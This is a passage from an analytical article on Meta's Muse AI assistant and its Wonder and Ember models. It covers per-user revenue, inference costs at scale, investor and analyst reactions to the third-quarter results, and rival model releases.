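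Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn even more per user. For Meta to earn $300 a year from fees alone, a user would have to buy $10,000 of goods through Muse at a 3% fee, or fifty orders of $200. At a 10% fee, $3,000 of purchases would be enough, but a grocer with a 2% or 3% profit margin couldn't pay it. Zuckerberg may have meant a broader measure. In Eastmoney's version, he adds that the figure covers revenue from Muse users across all of Meta's apps, and much of that would be advertising Meta already sells.

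Shops also have to give the agent access. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said Meta was working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for a customer's agent to deal securely with a company's own agent. She conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven". Osmonbekov points out that a shop that joins may gain customers but gives Meta more influence over which sellers those customers find. That influence may explain why Amazon has refused to let Muse shop on its site.

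A 1% increase in Meta's ad revenue would be worth about $2.5 billion a year. By comparison, a 3% fee would bring in $180 million a year if a quarter of Muse's 10 million users each made one $200 purchase a month. Zuckerberg said Meta had begun testing whether Wonder could improve the company's recommendation and ad systems on its own. Wonder would do the work of engineers, while much smaller specialized models would still choose the ads.

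This could be the most valuable use of Wonder and also the hardest to measure. Without Wonder, ad prices rose by 14% in the third quarter and the number of ads shown rose by 10%, and Li attributed part of the price increase to a stronger economy. Meta could measure Wonder's contribution by testing its changes on a random sample of users, as it does with other changes to its apps, but investors would see only the total.

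According to Eastmoney, Zuckerberg also said users will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalize their content and ads. At launch, Meta promised not to share Muse conversations with its ad systems. An option that people knowingly turn on would be compatible with that promise, but after the disputes over notifications and screen access, the wording of the setup screen would matter a great deal.

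Li listed tokens bought from other AI companies among the reasons for higher costs in the third quarter. Wonder could reduce that spending by replacing some of those tokens. The larger saving is hypothetical, since it is the money Meta would otherwise have to spend running another company's models at its own scale. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, a note on the results for the third quarter of 2025, argued that this would not be economic and that Meta should therefore train its own models.

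### Muse Ember and the cost of a free agent

Prices for Muse Ember, the small model that Meta released on 9 November, support Morningstar's point about scale, and they are also a problem for Wonder. Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis gives the price of cached input as $0.004. For the earlier task, with 2 million input tokens, mostly cached, and 100,000 output tokens, the list prices work out as follows:

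| Model | One task | One task a day for a year | The same for a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $3.16 | $1,153 | $1.15 trillion |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $0.95 | $345 | $345 billion |
| Muse Ember | $0.08 | $28 | $28 billion |

Meta's apps took in $64.2 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $70 per daily user worldwide. Zuckerberg wants Muse to serve billions of people. At these prices, running one task a day for a user would cost sixteen times Meta's average revenue per user on Wonder, and less than half that revenue on Ember.

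List prices may include a profit margin or be set below cost, so Meta's real costs could be quite different. Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing power at least ten times as efficiently within a year. If that made Wonder ten times cheaper, it would still cost $115 per person per year, while Ember would cost under $3.

A product can use both models. If Muse sent 95% of tasks to Ember and the hardest 5% to Wonder, the average task would cost 23 cents, three times as much as with Ember alone, and Wonder would account for about two thirds of the bill. Even occasional use of Wonder therefore has to be worth a lot. This fits the plan Zuckerberg described, in which most people pay nothing and those who want the best models or many tokens subscribe.

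Meta charges the same for Ember as Anthropic does for Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI does for GPT-6 Luna, except that it charges less than Anthropic for cached input. Meta may have set the price to match its competitors, so the price is limited evidence of its costs.

Meta sells Ember through its API and in Muse Code, so the free app may run on another small model. Three days before Ember came out, Meta had moved Muse's users to specialized versions of existing models, which it had trained using Wonder. On the October call, Zuckerberg had also promised that a lighter model would soon match Wonder's intelligence more efficiently. Ember equals Wonder on a test of business workflows but is eight points behind on the whole index, so either Ember is the promised model and only partly fulfills the promise, or that model has not been released yet.

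The specialized models and Ember suggest that Wonder can also be used to train cheaper models, which can make it valuable even if few customers use it directly. Meta has not shown how much better the cheaper models are as a result.

### How investors and analysts responded

Investors were already worried about Meta's spending. When the company raised its spending forecast in the spring to between $125 billion and $145 billion, its shares fell despite good earnings, S&P Global (2026) reported in May. Meta's managers said at the time that returns from AI would grow gradually over several years.

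At the launch on 12 October, Meta gave investors benchmark scores and prices but no sales figures, and any change in the share price that day would also reflect the wider market. The results on 21 October are a slightly better guide to how investors judged Wonder. Veiga (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that the shares closed up 0.5% and were 5.7% higher than at the start of the year. That is a small gain for a period that included the releases of both the Muse app and Wonder, though the legal costs and heavy spending fell in the same months.

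Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading that evening, by more than 5% according to an early report by Gerut and by 2.9% according to Veiga's report about two hours later. Gerut attributed the rise to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's AI tools. Revenue had beaten analysts' expectations by more than $1 billion and the Muse figures were also new, so nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, was due to Wonder. On the same day, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal the order.

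Analysts mostly asked when the spending would produce a return. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, wrote before the results that investors still wanted clarity on how it would benefit shareholders. Gerut quotes her estimate that the technology industry will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. On the call, analysts pressed Meta about Muse's computing needs and the obstacles to shopping through AI agents. According to Eastmoney's summary, AI may begin to add revenue in 2027 but will take longer to do so on a large scale.

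Writers on AI paid more attention to the models. Constantin thought the release was narrow given how much Meta had spent. Lambert wrote in a headline that Meta was shaking up both the open and the closed frontier. If Siegler was right in September that a great product matters more now, Meta didn't need Wonder to be the leading model.

### Five weeks of rival releases

| Date | Company | Release |
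|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
| 15 October | Meta | Muse Spark Open |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Meta | Muse Ember |
| By 17 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Within 37 days of the launch, three of Wonder's four main competitors (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) had successors, and Anthropic's new Fable had overtaken the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5. In this period, Meta released an older model with open weights and a small, cheap model. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta was developing a larger model than Wonder.

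### Is it enough to be close?

Nearly matching its rivals' models may well be enough for Muse to compete. Meta can offer Muse to 3.64 billion people without paying another company for distribution, and it planned to add Muse to its smart glasses in November. Someone who has connected a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card to Muse, and told it about a family's allergies, would lose that setup by switching to a rival whose model scores a few points higher. Most errands also don't need the best model. On the business workflow test, even Ember did as well as Wonder and GPT-6 Astra.

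Meta's billions of users don't help it keep API customers. A developer who reaches several companies' models through a gateway can often switch by changing the model's name in a settings file. To keep these customers, Meta has to offer a better or cheaper model than its competitors, and by November Wonder was neither. Programmers who use Muse Code are somewhat less likely to switch because they get used to a tool, but many of them try new ones every month.

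Critics can fairly ask why Meta trains frontier models at all if it only needs to be close to the best. Morningstar showed why Meta shouldn't rent another company's model, but Meta could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers. In late October the best of these scored about 46 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than Wonder. Using an open-weight model would have saved Meta the cost of training, but Meta would have depended on another developer to keep publishing its weights under a license that allowed such use. Meta would also have had no say in how that developer trained the model to handle private data or ask before spending money.

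Dropping frontier training would save Meta far less than $140 billion. The company would need most of the same data centers to serve a billion agents, whoever had trained the model, and it would still need computers for its ads. The extra cost of competing at the frontier is only the share spent on training and research. To judge whether Meta is overpaying to compete there, investors would need to know that share and how much Wonder adds to retention and ad revenue. If Muse users who got Wonder stayed no longer than those who got a cheap model, the case for spending so much on the next, larger model would be weak.
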